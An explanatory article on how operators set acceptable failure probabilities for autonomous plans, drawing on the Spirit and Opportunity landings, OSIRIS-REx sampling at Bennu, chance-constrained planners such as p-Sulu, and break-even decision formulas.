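# Choosing an acceptable failure probability for executing an autonomous plan

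## What is decided when an operator sets a minimum chance of success?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a plan without step-by-step human command. A plan is a sequence of actions or a rule for choosing them. Few plans are certain to work, so someone has to set a threshold in advance, which is the lowest estimated probability of success at which the system may execute the plan. The failure limit, written Δ, is one minus the threshold, so a threshold of 95% and a failure limit of 5% express the same rule. Spaceflight offers unusually clear examples because mission teams have published their numbers and the arithmetic behind them.

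### Two landings on Mars

In January 2004 NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars. Each entered the atmosphere directly from interplanetary space and did not steer on the way down. Each mission had allowed for up to six course corrections during the cruise, and before each one the team had to decide whether the course was already good enough. *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, by Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, describes one factor in that decision, the estimated probability of an "in-spec" landing, meaning one within the lander's design limits. By this factor, no correction was needed if the estimate was at least 91% for Spirit, bound for Gusev crater, or 96% for Opportunity, bound for Meridiani Planum. A peer review approved both thresholds in March 2003, at the same meeting that selected the two sites.

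The estimate had two ingredients. The team simulated the entry many times over, varying the approach path, air density, winds and properties of the spacecraft, and fitted an ellipse to the simulated landing points. Laying the ellipse over a hazard map gave the chance of coming down on each type of terrain. Separate simulations of the lander hitting the ground, bouncing and rolling gave the chance of staying within limits on each type. The total is a weighted sum:

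P(within limits) = Σᵢ P(landing on terrain i) × P(within limits on terrain i)

For Spirit's final approach, Knocke and colleagues report an 85% chance of landing on cratered plains, 13% to 15% on more heavily cratered plains, at most 1% on rough "etched" terrain and at most 0.2% on fresh craters. The table's second column gives an illustrative split chosen to fit those ranges, and the third gives the published values.

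| Terrain at Gusev | Chance of landing there | Chance of staying within limits there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cratered plains | 85% | 97.6% | 82.96% |
| Heavily cratered plains | 14% | 97.6% | 13.66% |
| Etched terrain | 0.8% | 89.4% | 0.72% |
| Fresh craters | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 97.3% |

The Spirit mission's own final estimate of its chance of success was 97%. Most of the remaining 2.7 points came from the plains, where the lander had a 2.4% chance of exceeding its limits even on the best ground available. Better aim therefore could not have raised the estimate above 97.6%. The estimate also assumed that the hardware and software would work as designed.

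The team counted any landing outside the design limits as a failure, even if the lander might survive. It scored fresh craters at zero, for example, although it expected a lander to survive in many of them. An operator has to define failure before setting a threshold. If the team had counted only destroyed rovers as failures, 91% would have been a different rule.

In December 2003, Spirit's estimated chance of success was between 38% and 47%, because the edge of a region marked "not survivable" ran close to the centre of the landing ellipse. Eight days before arrival, the team fired the thrusters, which moved the landing point about 54 km northeast, according to JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status*. The estimate rose to 97% and stayed there, and managers skipped the last two optional corrections, as JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Spirit Mission Status* (2004) records. Opportunity's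 last correction raised its estimate from formally 0% to 99%. The estimate had been 0% because the spacecraft was heading into the atmosphere far too steeply and towards ground that nobody had characterised.

So the 91% figure helped decide whether to correct Spirit's course, not whether to land. Spirit could not wait in orbit around Mars, and it would have come down whether the estimate was 40% or 97%. The plan being judged was to coast on and land on the present course. The fallback, meaning what the system does if it does not execute the plan, was another thruster burn. If the last opportunity for a burn had passed with the estimate at 80%, the rover would still have come down, with that 80% chance. The figure was one of several factors the team weighed when deciding whether to make a correction.

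It remains odd that the two rovers had different thresholds. Losing either would have been a loss of much the same size, yet the rule tolerated a 9% chance of an out-of-limits landing for Spirit and 4% for Opportunity. Knocke and colleagues give no reason. They do call Gusev the more challenging site, with more hazardous areas packed more closely together, and this suggests an explanation, though it is an inference. The best ground at Meridiani gave a 99.3% chance of staying within limits, against 97.6% at Gusev. A 96% rule at Gusev would have left only 1.6 points for every other source of trouble, and it might have sent the team into further burns for very small gains. Burns have costs: each one introduces errors of its own and adds work on the ground. The team cancelled one of Opportunity's corrections partly because it was so small, and partly to keep activity down after solar flares had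 led to a precautionary reboot of both spacecraft. (The terrain figures are the final ones, and the reviewers of March 2003 may have seen others.)

If that reading is right, the two thresholds were for deciding whether a correction was worth making. An operator asking how large a chance of losing a rover is tolerable would expect equal thresholds for equal losses. NASA had in effect dealt with that question when it chose the sites, weighing safety against scientific merit and accepting a rougher landing at Gusev.

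### A spacecraft that could back away

Sixteen years later, the OSIRIS-REx mission left the last step of such a decision to the spacecraft. It had to touch the asteroid Bennu for a few seconds with a collecting head on the end of an arm and bring home at least 60 g of loose material. The designers had planned for a sampling site 50 m across, but Bennu was covered in boulders, and the usable area at the chosen site, Nightingale, was only about 8 m across, according to NASA's *OSIRIS-REx* (2020). The spacecraft might also tip by as much as 25 degrees on contact and hit a boulder as it backed away.

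Nobody could guarantee a hit on so small a patch, so the mission used software that could call off the attempt. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, by Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, describes how it worked. People on the ground mapped where contact might be unsafe. During the descent, the software matched camera images against a stored catalogue of landmarks and predicted where the spacecraft would touch, with a margin of error. At an altitude of 5 m, it combined that prediction with the hazard map to calculate the probability of unsafe contact. If the probability exceeded a preset level, the thrusters fired and the spacecraft backed away, a manoeuvre the team called a wave-off.

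At 10 cm per second, the last 5 m took about 50 seconds. Bennu was then more than 322 million km from Earth, and a radio signal needed about 18 minutes to cover that distance. There was no time to consult anyone, so people had to make all their judgments beforehand, by drawing the map and choosing the level. With Spirit, by contrast, managers could wait for several more days of tracking data before deciding whether to make a fifth correction.

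The mission required that the probability of unsafe contact be no more than 1%. To leave some margin, the engineers worked from 0.5% for the site as a whole and derived the onboard trigger from that. The trigger applies to one descent, given where the spacecraft is heading at 5 m. The site-wide probability averages over all the descents that might occur, many of them towards clear ground, and counts only those that the software allows to continue. The trigger can therefore be looser than 0.5% while the site-wide probability stays within that limit. A failure limit is incomplete unless the operator says whether it applies to a single descent or to the whole site.

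Berry and colleagues then define the probability of success as what is left after subtracting both ways of falling short:

P(success) = 1 − P(wave-off) − P(unsafe contact)

*OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) puts the predicted chance of a wave-off at Nightingale at less than 8%. *OSIRIS-REx To Attempt TAG of Asteroid Bennu* (We Report Space, 2020) gave a figure below 6% on the day of the attempt. With a further 0.5% allowance for unsafe contact, the predicted chance of a safe touch is roughly 91.5% or better using the earlier 8% figure, and 93.5% or better using the later 6% figure. These two totals are calculated from the published figures; the mission did not announce them. On 20 October 2020 the spacecraft came within 1 m of its target and collected a sample at the first attempt (Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, 2022, *Contact with Bennu! Flight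 Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection*).

### Missing the goal and doing harm

Bennu's 91.5% happens to be close to Spirit's threshold of 91%, but the remaining percentages cover different outcomes. Spirit's 9% covered landings that could have destroyed the rover. At Bennu, 8 of the 8.5 percentage points were wave-offs, which would have left the spacecraft intact and able to try again, and only the other half point was for possible damage.

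Failing to reach a goal and causing harm are separate outcomes and need separate limits. They differ in severity, which is how bad the consequences of a failure are, regardless of how likely it is. A single success probability doesn't show this difference, since a plan with a 92% chance of success might have an 8% chance of a wasted trip or an 8% chance of a crash. Sometimes missing the goal is itself the harm, as when an ambulance fails to arrive. A plan can also reach its goal but hurt someone on the way, and a success rate that measures only task completion will still count that plan as a success.

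In choosing a site at Bennu, the mission team treated the limit on damage to the spacecraft separately from the chance of collecting enough material. An attempt at the backup site, Osprey, was about ten times less likely than one at Nightingale to end in a wave-off, but Osprey had less of the fine-grained material that the collecting head could take in. Burns and Lauretta, the mission's project manager and principal investigator, recount that the advisory board split. The majority preferred Nightingale because a touch there was more likely to yield enough material. A minority preferred Osprey because they thought any attempt that reached the surface would probably collect enough. Burns and Lauretta's maps of the two sites use the same 0.5% threshold for damage to the spacecraft. On those figures, the board was weighing the risk of touching nothing against the risk of collecting too little,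 and the limit on damage did not change. Burns and Lauretta chose Nightingale, and NASA's associate administrator for science agreed.

A wave-off would have done much less harm than a wreck, but it would still have made another attempt harder. We Report Space noted that firing the thrusters at 5 m would have disturbed the surface and made the hazard map useless. A further attempt would probably have had to be at Osprey, and the spacecraft carried only three canisters of the nitrogen gas that stirs up the sample, according to Astronomy's *OSIRIS-REx poised to snatch samples from asteroid Bennu tomorrow* (2020). A more cautious trigger would have protected the hardware better but used up opportunities faster.

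The events after the touch show how much a threshold depends on its fallback. The team had agreed to lean towards sealing the sample in its return capsule if the evidence gave a better than 90% chance that it held more than 60 g. They planned to estimate the added mass mainly by spinning the spacecraft with its arm extended. The error was ±45 g (three standard deviations), so the reading had to exceed 80 g to support 90% confidence. Then images showed material escaping past a rock that had wedged a flap open, and each movement of the arm let out more. The leadership cancelled the measurement and had the sample stowed at once. The 90% rule had rested on the assumption that the team could wait and measure with little downside, but measuring would now have spilled some of the sample. The capsule brought back 121.6 g, about twice the requirement.

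### Who runs the risk, and how often

The designer is the person or company that builds the system and sets its defaults. The operator uses the system and commands or supervises it. These roles overlapped for OSIRIS-REx, since Lockheed Martin both built and flew the spacecraft, under mission leadership whose project manager was responsible for the spacecraft's safety. The roles are separate when one firm sells a delivery drone and another flies it. A pedestrian beneath the drone is a risk bearer, meaning anyone who would be harmed if the plan failed, whether or not they chose the risk.

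Exposure is the number of plans, hours, miles or encounters over which a system runs a risk. Spirit landed once, OSIRIS-REx could make at most three attempts to collect a sample, and a fleet of drones may make thousands of flights a day. A failure limit of 1% is ambiguous unless someone specifies whether it covers one flight, one mission or a year of service.

On Mars and at Bennu, the risk fell mostly on the space agency, its partners and the scientists, who had chosen it or had worked for years to get the data. When OSIRIS-REx returned to Earth in September 2023 to drop its capsule over a military test range in Utah, people on the ground were also at risk. Burns and Lauretta write that the criteria for release concerned the readiness of the spacecraft and the safety of those people, not scientific value. The team would release the capsule only if the spacecraft was able to do so and the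 predicted landing point lay inside a predefined area of the range. Otherwise, the spacecraft would have carried the sample into an orbit closer to the Sun than its designers had allowed for. The mission accepted the possible loss of the sample to keep the capsule away from people who had no part in the decision.

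## How does a planner keep a plan within a failure limit?

At Bennu, people designed the descent and the software only decided whether to break it off. A planner has a harder job. It searches through a very large number of possible plans for one that is cheap and also stays within the failure limit from beginning to end. The usual way to pose the problem is with a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of a stated failure stay at or below Δ. Charnes and Cooper proposed the form in 1959. For a plan with N safety conditions it reads:

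minimise E[cost of the plan]

subject to Pr(C₁, C₂, …, C_N all hold) ≥ 1 − Δ

E[…] is the expected (average) cost, which might be fuel, time or distance. Each C is one condition at one moment, such as "at minute 12 the aircraft is outside the storm".

A planner could instead add a penalty for failure to the fuel use and minimise the total, but nobody can tell in advance how much risk a given penalty will allow. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, tested this approach on a simulated vehicle crossing a square that contained one obstacle, which they placed at random 100 times. With a penalty of 1, every planned path ran straight through the obstacle, because a detour would have added more to the total than the penalty did. With a penalty of 10, the chance of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on the obstacle's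 position. With a penalty of 100, it still ranged from 0.9% to 12%. An operator who has promised that no more than 1% of trips will fail therefore needs to include that limit as a constraint in the planning problem.

### Replacing one hard probability with a sum

The constraint is hard to check. A gust that pushes an aircraft sideways at minute 3 leaves it off course at minute 4, so the planner cannot treat the risks at the two moments as independent. It has to calculate the probability that all the conditions hold together. For a plan with 50 steps on a flat map, that means integrating a probability distribution over 100 dimensions, inside a region whose shape depends on the obstacles. No formula gives this integral, and the optimiser would have to calculate it again for every path it considers.

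Simulation is one way round this. A method called Particle Control samples possible disturbances and looks for the optimal path among those that keep the share of samples ending in failure below Δ. When Ono and colleagues ran it with a 1% limit and 100 samples, the resulting paths failed 12.4% of the time on average, probably because the optimiser fits the path to those 100 samples and misses risks that don't appear in them. More samples would help, but a single problem with 300 samples took well over an hour, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

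Boole's inequality offers a much cheaper test. Write F₁ for the event that condition C₁ fails, and so on. Then:

Pr(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_N) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … + Pr(F_N)

If the planner keeps the sum on the right at or below Δ, the true probability of failure on the left cannot exceed Δ. Each term covers one condition at one moment, so the software can compute it from a single curve when the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped). The inequality holds whether or not the steps are independent.

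The sum can overstate the risk because it counts some failures more than once. A run that clips a rock at step 2 and again at step 3 is one failed run, but it adds to both terms. The sum is exact if no run can fail twice, but if all N conditions always fail together, the true probability is only Δ/N and the planner is far more cautious than it needs to be. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the exact case. With independent failures, for instance, a plan that uses up a 1% limit fails a little over 0.99% of the time. Because the sum can be too high, the planner will sometimes reject a plan that meets the limit. The sum will understate the risk if the bell curve understates the errors, since the inequality only accounts for overlap between failures.

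### Sharing out the limit

Once the limit has become a sum, the planner can choose how much of it each step may use. Risk allocation is the division of one overall failure limit among the steps or parts of a plan. Each share fixes a safety margin. If the position error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a step with share δ needs

margin = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error stays below with probability p.

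Suppose three steps share Δ = 5%, the standard deviation is 1 m, and the only way forward passes 2 m from a rock at the first step. Here are three ways to divide the same 5%:

| Division | Step beside the rock | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.67%, margin 2.13 m | 1.67%, margin 2.13 m | 1.67%, margin 2.13 m |
| Most of the risk at the rock | 4%, margin 1.75 m | 0.5%, margin 2.58 m | 0.5%, margin 2.58 m |
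| Just enough at the rock | 2.28%, margin 2.00 m | 1.36%, margin 2.21 m | 1.36%, margin 2.21 m |

With equal shares, the path needs 2.13 m of clearance at the rock but has only 2 m, so the software rejects it. If the rock step is allowed a 4% chance of failure, the path is acceptable, provided the other two steps each have 2.58 m of clearance. In the bottom row, the rock step gets only the share that 2 m of clearance requires, so the other steps need only 2.21 m each.

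The trade works because the tail of a bell curve is thin. Cutting a step's share from 1.67% to 0.5% removes more than two thirds of its permitted risk but adds only 45 cm to the margin, which doesn't lengthen the path on open ground. Ono and colleagues compare the planner to a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1%. A good driver takes the risk at a corner, where driving close to the wall shortens the path, rather than on a straight, where it gains nothing.

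They measured the gain on a similar course with a randomly placed obstacle, again using 100 positions and a failure limit of 1%. Cost here means control effort.

| Method | Average chance of failure | Average cost | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
| Particle Control, 100 samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

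With equal shares, the paths used about a fiftieth of the permitted risk and had a 9% higher cost than those with optimised shares. Both methods use Boole's inequality, so very little of the caution with equal shares came from the inequality, and most came from the equal division. Particle Control had the lowest cost only because it broke the limit. Optimising the shares took about 130 times as long as fixing them in advance, which may matter for a vehicle that has to replan while moving.

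### The p-Sulu planner

Optimised risk allocation is the core of p-Sulu (Probabilistic Sulu), a planner by Ono, Williams and Blackmore. They built it on an earlier planner, Sulu, which ignores uncertainty. One motivating case was a Boeing concept for small automated aircraft that carry individuals and families. A passenger might ask to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, reach a scenic area within 30 minutes, stay there for 5 to 10 minutes, and avoid a storm and a no-fly zone throughout.

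The user gives p-Sulu an estimate of the starting position with its uncertainty, a model of how the vehicle moves and how strongly disturbances push it, the list of goals with their time windows and failure limits, and an objective to minimise. The model is linear and its disturbances are Gaussian. Uncertainty would normally grow with every step, so the planner also assumes a controller that steers back towards the planned path in proportion to the error. A large enough error would require more force than the engines can deliver, so the planner also reserves part of the failure limit for that possibility.

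If there are no obstacles and the timetable is fixed, finding the best path and the best shares of the failure limit is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. Obstacles make the problem harder because the planner must choose which side to pass them on, and flexible timing adds more choices. p-Sulu handles these choices with branch and bound, a search that discards a group of options when even an optimistic estimate for the group is worse than a plan it has already found.

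In one test, a vehicle had 15 minutes to reach a goal through two waypoints, with obstacles near the route. Sulu's path left no margin and had a 94.1% chance of hitting an obstacle. When the chance of hitting an obstacle was limited to 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, p-Sulu's paths had simulated failure rates of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. The simulations used the same Gaussian model as the planner, so they checked its arithmetic but not whether the model was accurate. The rates also count only collisions at the planner's time steps. On the published map, one path appears to cut across an obstacle between two steps, and the planner would need extra margins to rule that out.

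The results were close to the limits because an optimiser uses as much of the allowed risk as it can if doing so improves its objective. For example, Ono and colleagues simulated the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese cargo craft, approaching the International Space Station from below and pausing at set points on the way. They chose their own limits for the simulation, allowing a 0.5% chance of leaving the cone-shaped zone in which the craft's laser can find its reflector and another 0.5% chance of missing one of the set points.

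A conventional path up the middle of the cone had less than a one-in-a-million chance of breaking either condition. The p-Sulu path raised the chances to 0.24% and 0.29%, but saved 11.9 kg of fuel on a 16,500 kg vehicle. The saving may be worth the added risk, since leaving the cone is not a collision. But an operator who set the limit at 0.5% as a loose upper bound, expecting the actual risk to be far lower, would have unknowingly accepted thousands of times more risk than on the conventional path.

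The planner's computing time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles, and it only handles errors whose probabilities are easy to look up, such as Gaussian ones. Strawser and Williams (2022), in *Motion Planning Under Uncertainty with Complex Agents and Environments via Hybrid Search*, explain why these weaknesses matter with the example of an undersea glider sent to explore Kolumbo, a volcano on the seabed off Greece. Uncertain currents could sweep the glider into scorching vents. The scientists accept that they will lose some gliders, but want failures on fewer than 5% of missions. They also want quick answers, because they use the planner to compare routes. Recharging is slow, so they want the glider to use little energy.

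Treating the glider as a point with Gaussian errors could misjudge the 5% risk, because the glider has a shape and size and the seabed there is an irregular three-dimensional surface. Strawser and Williams split the search in two. One part picks the regions the glider should pass through, and the other fits a trajectory through them that respects the failure limit. The second part can estimate risk by simulation where no convenient probability curve exists.

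### Finding the price that makes a plan meet the limit

Each p-Sulu plan centres on one path. A lander that ends up far off course might do better to switch to a different target. To do that, it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might reach. Dynamic programming computes a policy by working backwards from the last step, where the penalty for each state is known. At each earlier step, it picks the action for each state that gives the lowest expected total penalty from there on. The policy can be stored in a look-up table on a spacecraft with little computing power.

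This works only if the quantity to minimise is a sum of costs at each step. A limit on the whole plan does not have that form. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, use Boole's inequality to give it one: they require the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most Δ. They then add a charge λ for each unsafe step and let dynamic programming solve

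minimise E[cost + λ × number of unsafe steps]

This brings back the penalty, but now the algorithm adjusts it separately for each problem. Raising λ never makes the best policy riskier, so the search is simple:

1. Solve the problem with λ = 0. If the cheapest policy already meets Δ, use it.
2. Ignore cost and find the lowest expected number of unsafe steps that any policy can achieve. If that is above Δ, report that no policy meets the limit.
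3. Otherwise take one value of λ that is too low to meet Δ and one that is high enough. Try a value in between, and let it replace whichever end it belongs to.
4. Repeat until the remaining error is negligible, and keep the policy for the upper value, which is the one that meets the limit.

The search usually took 10 to 30 rounds. Here λ is used only to reach Δ, though its final value could be read as an implied penalty for failure.

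Ono and colleagues tested the method on a future Mars landing scenario in which the aim could be corrected three times, by up to 3,000 m, 20 m and 6 m. They used real terrain from East Margaritifer, divided into four million one-metre squares, and counted landing on a slope or rock as a failure. The method minimised the distance the rover would have to drive after landing to visit a set number of science targets. With a failure limit of 1%, the search gave λ = 725, and the best aim point was near target D. With a limit of 0.1%, λ rose to 801 and the aim point moved to target E, where the drive was longer but the ground was clearer.

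At the 1% limit, the bound on the chance of failure was 0.990%, but at the 0.1% limit it was only 0.016%, about a sixth of what the limit allowed. Around λ = 800, the best aim point jumps from D to E and the risk drops with it, so no value of λ produces a risk of exactly 0.1%. The method can therefore miss a policy that meets the limit with less driving. The paper gives a formula for the most extra driving this can cause, which was 67 cm in this case.

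On a separate path-planning problem, plans made under limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of simulated runs, with 10,000 runs for each limit. The last rate is rough because it comes from only about six failures. The rates are below the limits partly because of Boole's inequality and partly because of jumps like the one between D and E.

### What a tighter limit costs

Three sets of simulations each measure the cost of one task under several failure limits. The indoor vehicle task comes from a test of p-Sulu, and the other two come from the work on dynamic programming.

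| Task and measure of cost | Δ = 10% | Δ = 1% | Δ = 0.1% | Δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor vehicle, control effort | 1.21 | 3.64 | 3.84 | not reported |
| Paths among random obstacles, average length in grid units | not reported | 82.6 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Mars landing, expected driving distance | not reported | 637.8 m | 644.8 m | 645.5 m |

In the indoor test, tightening the limit from 10% to 1% tripled the cost, because the vehicle could no longer use a narrow passage between a wall and an obstacle and had to go round. Tightening it again to 0.1% added only 5%. On Mars, most of the extra driving came from the switch from D to E, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% then added 72 cm. The largest increases occur when a tighter limit rules out a route or a target. If the route stays the same, a tighter limit only widens the margins.

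An operator can use a table like this to choose Δ. If a limit ten times stricter raises the plan's cost by 1%, there is little reason to keep the looser one, but if it triples the cost, the operator has to decide what the extra safety is worth. The small cost increases at very strict limits depend on the Gaussian assumption, under which tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% takes 0.76 standard deviations of extra margin, and tightening it to 0.01% takes another 0.63. If large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution implies, the required margins are wider and the right-hand columns are too optimistic.

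Allowing more time can also produce a better plan without loosening the failure limit. In a simulated Moon landing with the limit Δ fixed at 10%, allowing 100 days for the flight instead of 10 made a steeper arrival possible. That shrank the area where the lander might come down and cut the expected drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m.

### Separate limits in one plan

Suppose an operator accepts a 5% chance that a survey aircraft misses its science goals but only a 0.1% chance that it hits something. The planner needs a separate chance constraint for each, so that risk allocation takes place within each limit and cannot move risk from one to the other. Under a single combined limit of 5.1%, the optimiser could allocate the whole 5.1% to collisions if flying close to a cliff saved more fuel than surveying less thoroughly. With separate limits, the chance that either kind of failure occurs is still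 at most 5.1%, by Boole's inequality.

In p-Sulu, every goal or safety condition belongs to exactly one chance constraint, and each constraint has its own failure limit, Δ. For three simulated air-taxi flights, Ono and colleagues set limits of 10% on missing the right runway, 10% on missing the sights and 0.01% on entering a no-fly zone. Sulu's plans entered a no-fly zone between 23% and 37% of the time. For p-Sulu's plans, the figure was below 0.003% on all three flights, and the chances of missing a runway or the sights were between 7.7% and 9.2%. An approximate measure of fuel use was 11.5% to 13.6% higher with p-Sulu than with Sulu. A passenger might well object to a 9% chance of missing the runway, but the looser limit there did not weaken the protection around the no-fly zones.

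The λ method is harder to use with separate limits, at least in the version that Ono, Pavone and colleagues describe. That version is fast because it has only one limit, so it searches for only one value of λ. Two limits would each need their own value, and changing either value would alter the risk under both limits.

Recent work on monitoring AI systems also divides up a risk budget. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a system's expected harm among its data, hardware and model, with a budget for each. Their framework monitors a system in operation and does not plan actions. The division is also looser than risk allocation, because they present the sum of the three parts as an approximation of the total harm, whereas Boole's sum is a guaranteed upper bound.

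### When no plan meets the limit

A planner that finds no acceptable plan should at least report how far the lowest achievable risk is above the limit. Step 2 of the λ search computes the lowest risk that any policy can reach. If that is 3% and the limit is 1%, the operator can give up a goal, allow more time, cancel the task or knowingly accept a higher limit. If the computed risk is only just above the limit, it should be checked more closely, because it is a Boole sum and the true risk may be slightly lower.

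Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, built a planner that drops goals automatically. Their simulated solar-powered rover drives into dark parts of Cabeus Crater, near the Moon's south pole, to visit scientific waypoints in a fixed order. It must finish at a sunlit haven with enough battery charge. Faults stop it at random, on average once every 5 km, and each takes 10 hours to clear. A delay that may be harmless in sunlight can drain the battery in the dark.

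The planner first computes a recovery policy, which gives the best chance of reaching a haven from any place, time and battery level. It then searches backwards from the last waypoint for a route with at most a 2% risk of never reaching safety, assuming the rover will retreat after its first fault. If no route through all the waypoints qualifies, the planner drops the last one and tries again. When a fault occurs, the planner runs a new search from the rover's current state, and if no route qualifies, the rover retreats.

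On a drive with five waypoints, the risk of a plan that ignored faults peaked at 23%. Planning under the 2% limit lowered the peak to 1.7%, but the route was about half a kilometre longer and took 55.9 hours instead of 53.4. Lamarre and colleagues then simulated 10,000 drives with random faults, and 1.5% of them failed. On the same task, chance-constrained dynamic programming had 0.8% failures and visited nearly the same number of waypoints. It took two hours to compute a policy, though, while the new method took half an hour to compute its first plan.

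The 2% limit on the first plan assumes that the rover will retreat after any fault. But a rover that finds an acceptable new route carries on, with a new 2% limit from that point, so the risk over the whole drive could exceed 2%, although it did not in these simulations. The retreat itself has no limit. Before the drive starts, the planner can cancel it if even the recovery policy is too risky. A rover already in the dark with a low battery must follow the recovery policy, even if the risk is far above 2%.

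## How can the value of success and the cost of failure fix the threshold?

The planners described so far all take Δ as an input. An operator can work out Δ by judging what success is worth, how bad failure would be, and what the system could do instead of executing the plan.

### The break-even probability

Suppose success is worth G, failure costs L and not acting is worth 0, all in the same units. If the plan succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

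pG − (1 − p)L

Executing the plan is at least as good as not acting when this is zero or more, which means

p ≥ L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which executing the plan has the same expected value as not executing it. It depends only on the ratio of L to G.

| Cost of failure ÷ value of success | Break-even probability | Failure limit |
|---|---|---|
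| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 19 | 95% | 5% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

An operator who sets a 95% threshold is acting as if a failure costs 19 times what a success is worth. If a drone delivery is worth $100 and a crash would destroy $1,000,000 of the operator's own equipment, the threshold is about 99.99%.

A rough estimate of L is enough for the operator to rule out a threshold of 95%. The threshold would be 99.9% if the equipment were worth a tenth as much, and 99.999% if it were worth ten times as much. It is harder to estimate p precisely enough to tell whether a plan meets a threshold that high.

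The formula also values a gamble at its average result. A company that one crash would bankrupt should therefore include bankruptcy in L, as well as the price of the equipment. If failures can differ in severity, L is their average loss. If the losses fall on people who gain nothing from the plan, weighing them against the operator's gains needs a separate justification.

### What the fallback is worth

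Not acting is rarely worth exactly zero. If the fallback is worth F, executing the plan is better when pG − (1 − p)L ≥ F, which gives

p ≥ (L + F) / (G + L)

With G = 100 and L = 1,000, the threshold can be almost anything:

| Fallback | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel at no cost | 0 | 90.9% |
| Wait, and keep half the value of success | 50 | 95.5% |
| Wait, and keep nearly all of it | 90 | 99.1% |
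| Wait while the battery drains | −500 | 45.5% |

If waiting is worth as much as success, no plan with any risk is worth executing. But for a rover stranded in the dark, staying put may be nearly as bad as a failed drive, so even a drive with poor odds can be its best option.

Sometimes the fallback is a safer version of the same plan. If that version would succeed with probability q and costs an extra c, the system should go ahead with the original plan when

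p ≥ q − c / (G + L)

This is closer to the decision about Spirit, where the fallback was another burn. Under the simple break-even formula, Spirit's 91% threshold would mean that the loss from a failure was 10 times the value of a success, and Opportunity's 96% would make it 24 times, which is hard to believe for two such similar missions. The new formula gives a more plausible reading. After the last burns, the estimated probabilities of success were 97% for Spirit and 99% for Opportunity. If those were the best the team could hope for, the thresholds meant skipping a burn that would raise the probability by less than about 6 points for Spirit or 3 for Opportunity. That still treats a burn as a large loss, between 3% and 6% of everything at stake. But the reviewers set the thresholds before anyone had the final estimates.

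The value of asking a person as a fallback depends on p, because a good plan will usually be approved. Suppose the delay from asking lowers the payoff by 5, and the reviewer approves every plan that would work and stops every plan that would fail. Asking is then worth pG − 5. Executing without asking is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is better only if (1 − p)L is less than 5. With L = 1,000, the failure probability must be below 0.5%, so a quick and reliable reviewer raises the threshold for acting alone from 90.9% to 99.5%. If the reviewer caught only half of the failing plans, the threshold would be 99%. G doesn't affect the choice between asking and acting alone, because the reviewer delays good plans but doesn't block them.

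There is also a lower threshold, at a 5% chance of success. Below that, even asking is expected to lose more than it gains, so the system should drop the plan. Between 5% and 99.5%, it should ask.

Pauker and Kassirer applied the same reasoning to medicine in 1980. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease weighs the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one, and the ratio of the two fixes a break-even probability of disease. If a diagnostic test is available, this threshold splits into two. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result in between.

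### The price of failure inside a planner

A plan's failure probability can be below the break-even point and the plan can still be worse than an available alternative. With G = 100 and L = 1,000, the break-even point is 9.1%. A plan with a 4% chance of failure is worth 96 − 40 = 56, so it is better than cancelling if cancelling is worth 0. But suppose a detour cuts the risk to 1% and lowers the value by 10 whether or not the plan succeeds. The plan with the detour is worth 99 − 10 − 10 = 79, so the operator should take the detour.

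Rearranging the expected value shows how far to go in buying safety:

pG − (1 − p)L − cost = G − [cost + (G + L) × (1 − p)]

G is the same for every plan, so the best plan minimises the bracket. The chance-constrained dynamic programming of Ono and colleagues minimises a total of the same form, with λ in place of G + L. Once the algorithm has found the λ that meets Δ, the operator can read that λ as the implied cost of a failure compared with a success, in the planner's units of cost. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) points out that this is the usual interpretation of such a multiplier in constrained planning.

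In the simulated Mars landing, cost was the distance the rover had to drive to its science targets, so λ is in metres:

| Failure limit Δ | Implied cost of a failed landing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m of driving |
| 0.1% | 801 m of driving |
| 0.01% | 910 m of driving |

A 1% limit makes sense here only if losing the rover is about as bad as driving it an extra 725 m, and any real mission would drive much further than that to save its rover. Even the 0.01% limit is too loose on this reading, since the implied penalty for losing the rover is still under a kilometre of driving. Safety required little extra driving in this landscape, where going from 1% to 0.01% added less than 8 m to the expected drive. At a rockier site, the same 1% limit might imply a very large λ, and the operator might reasonably loosen it.

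An operator who has chosen Δ by feel can check it by solving the problem, converting λ into money or lost mission time, and comparing the result with the actual loss from a failure. If the actual loss is far higher, Δ should be smaller, and if it is far lower, the plan gives up too much for safety.

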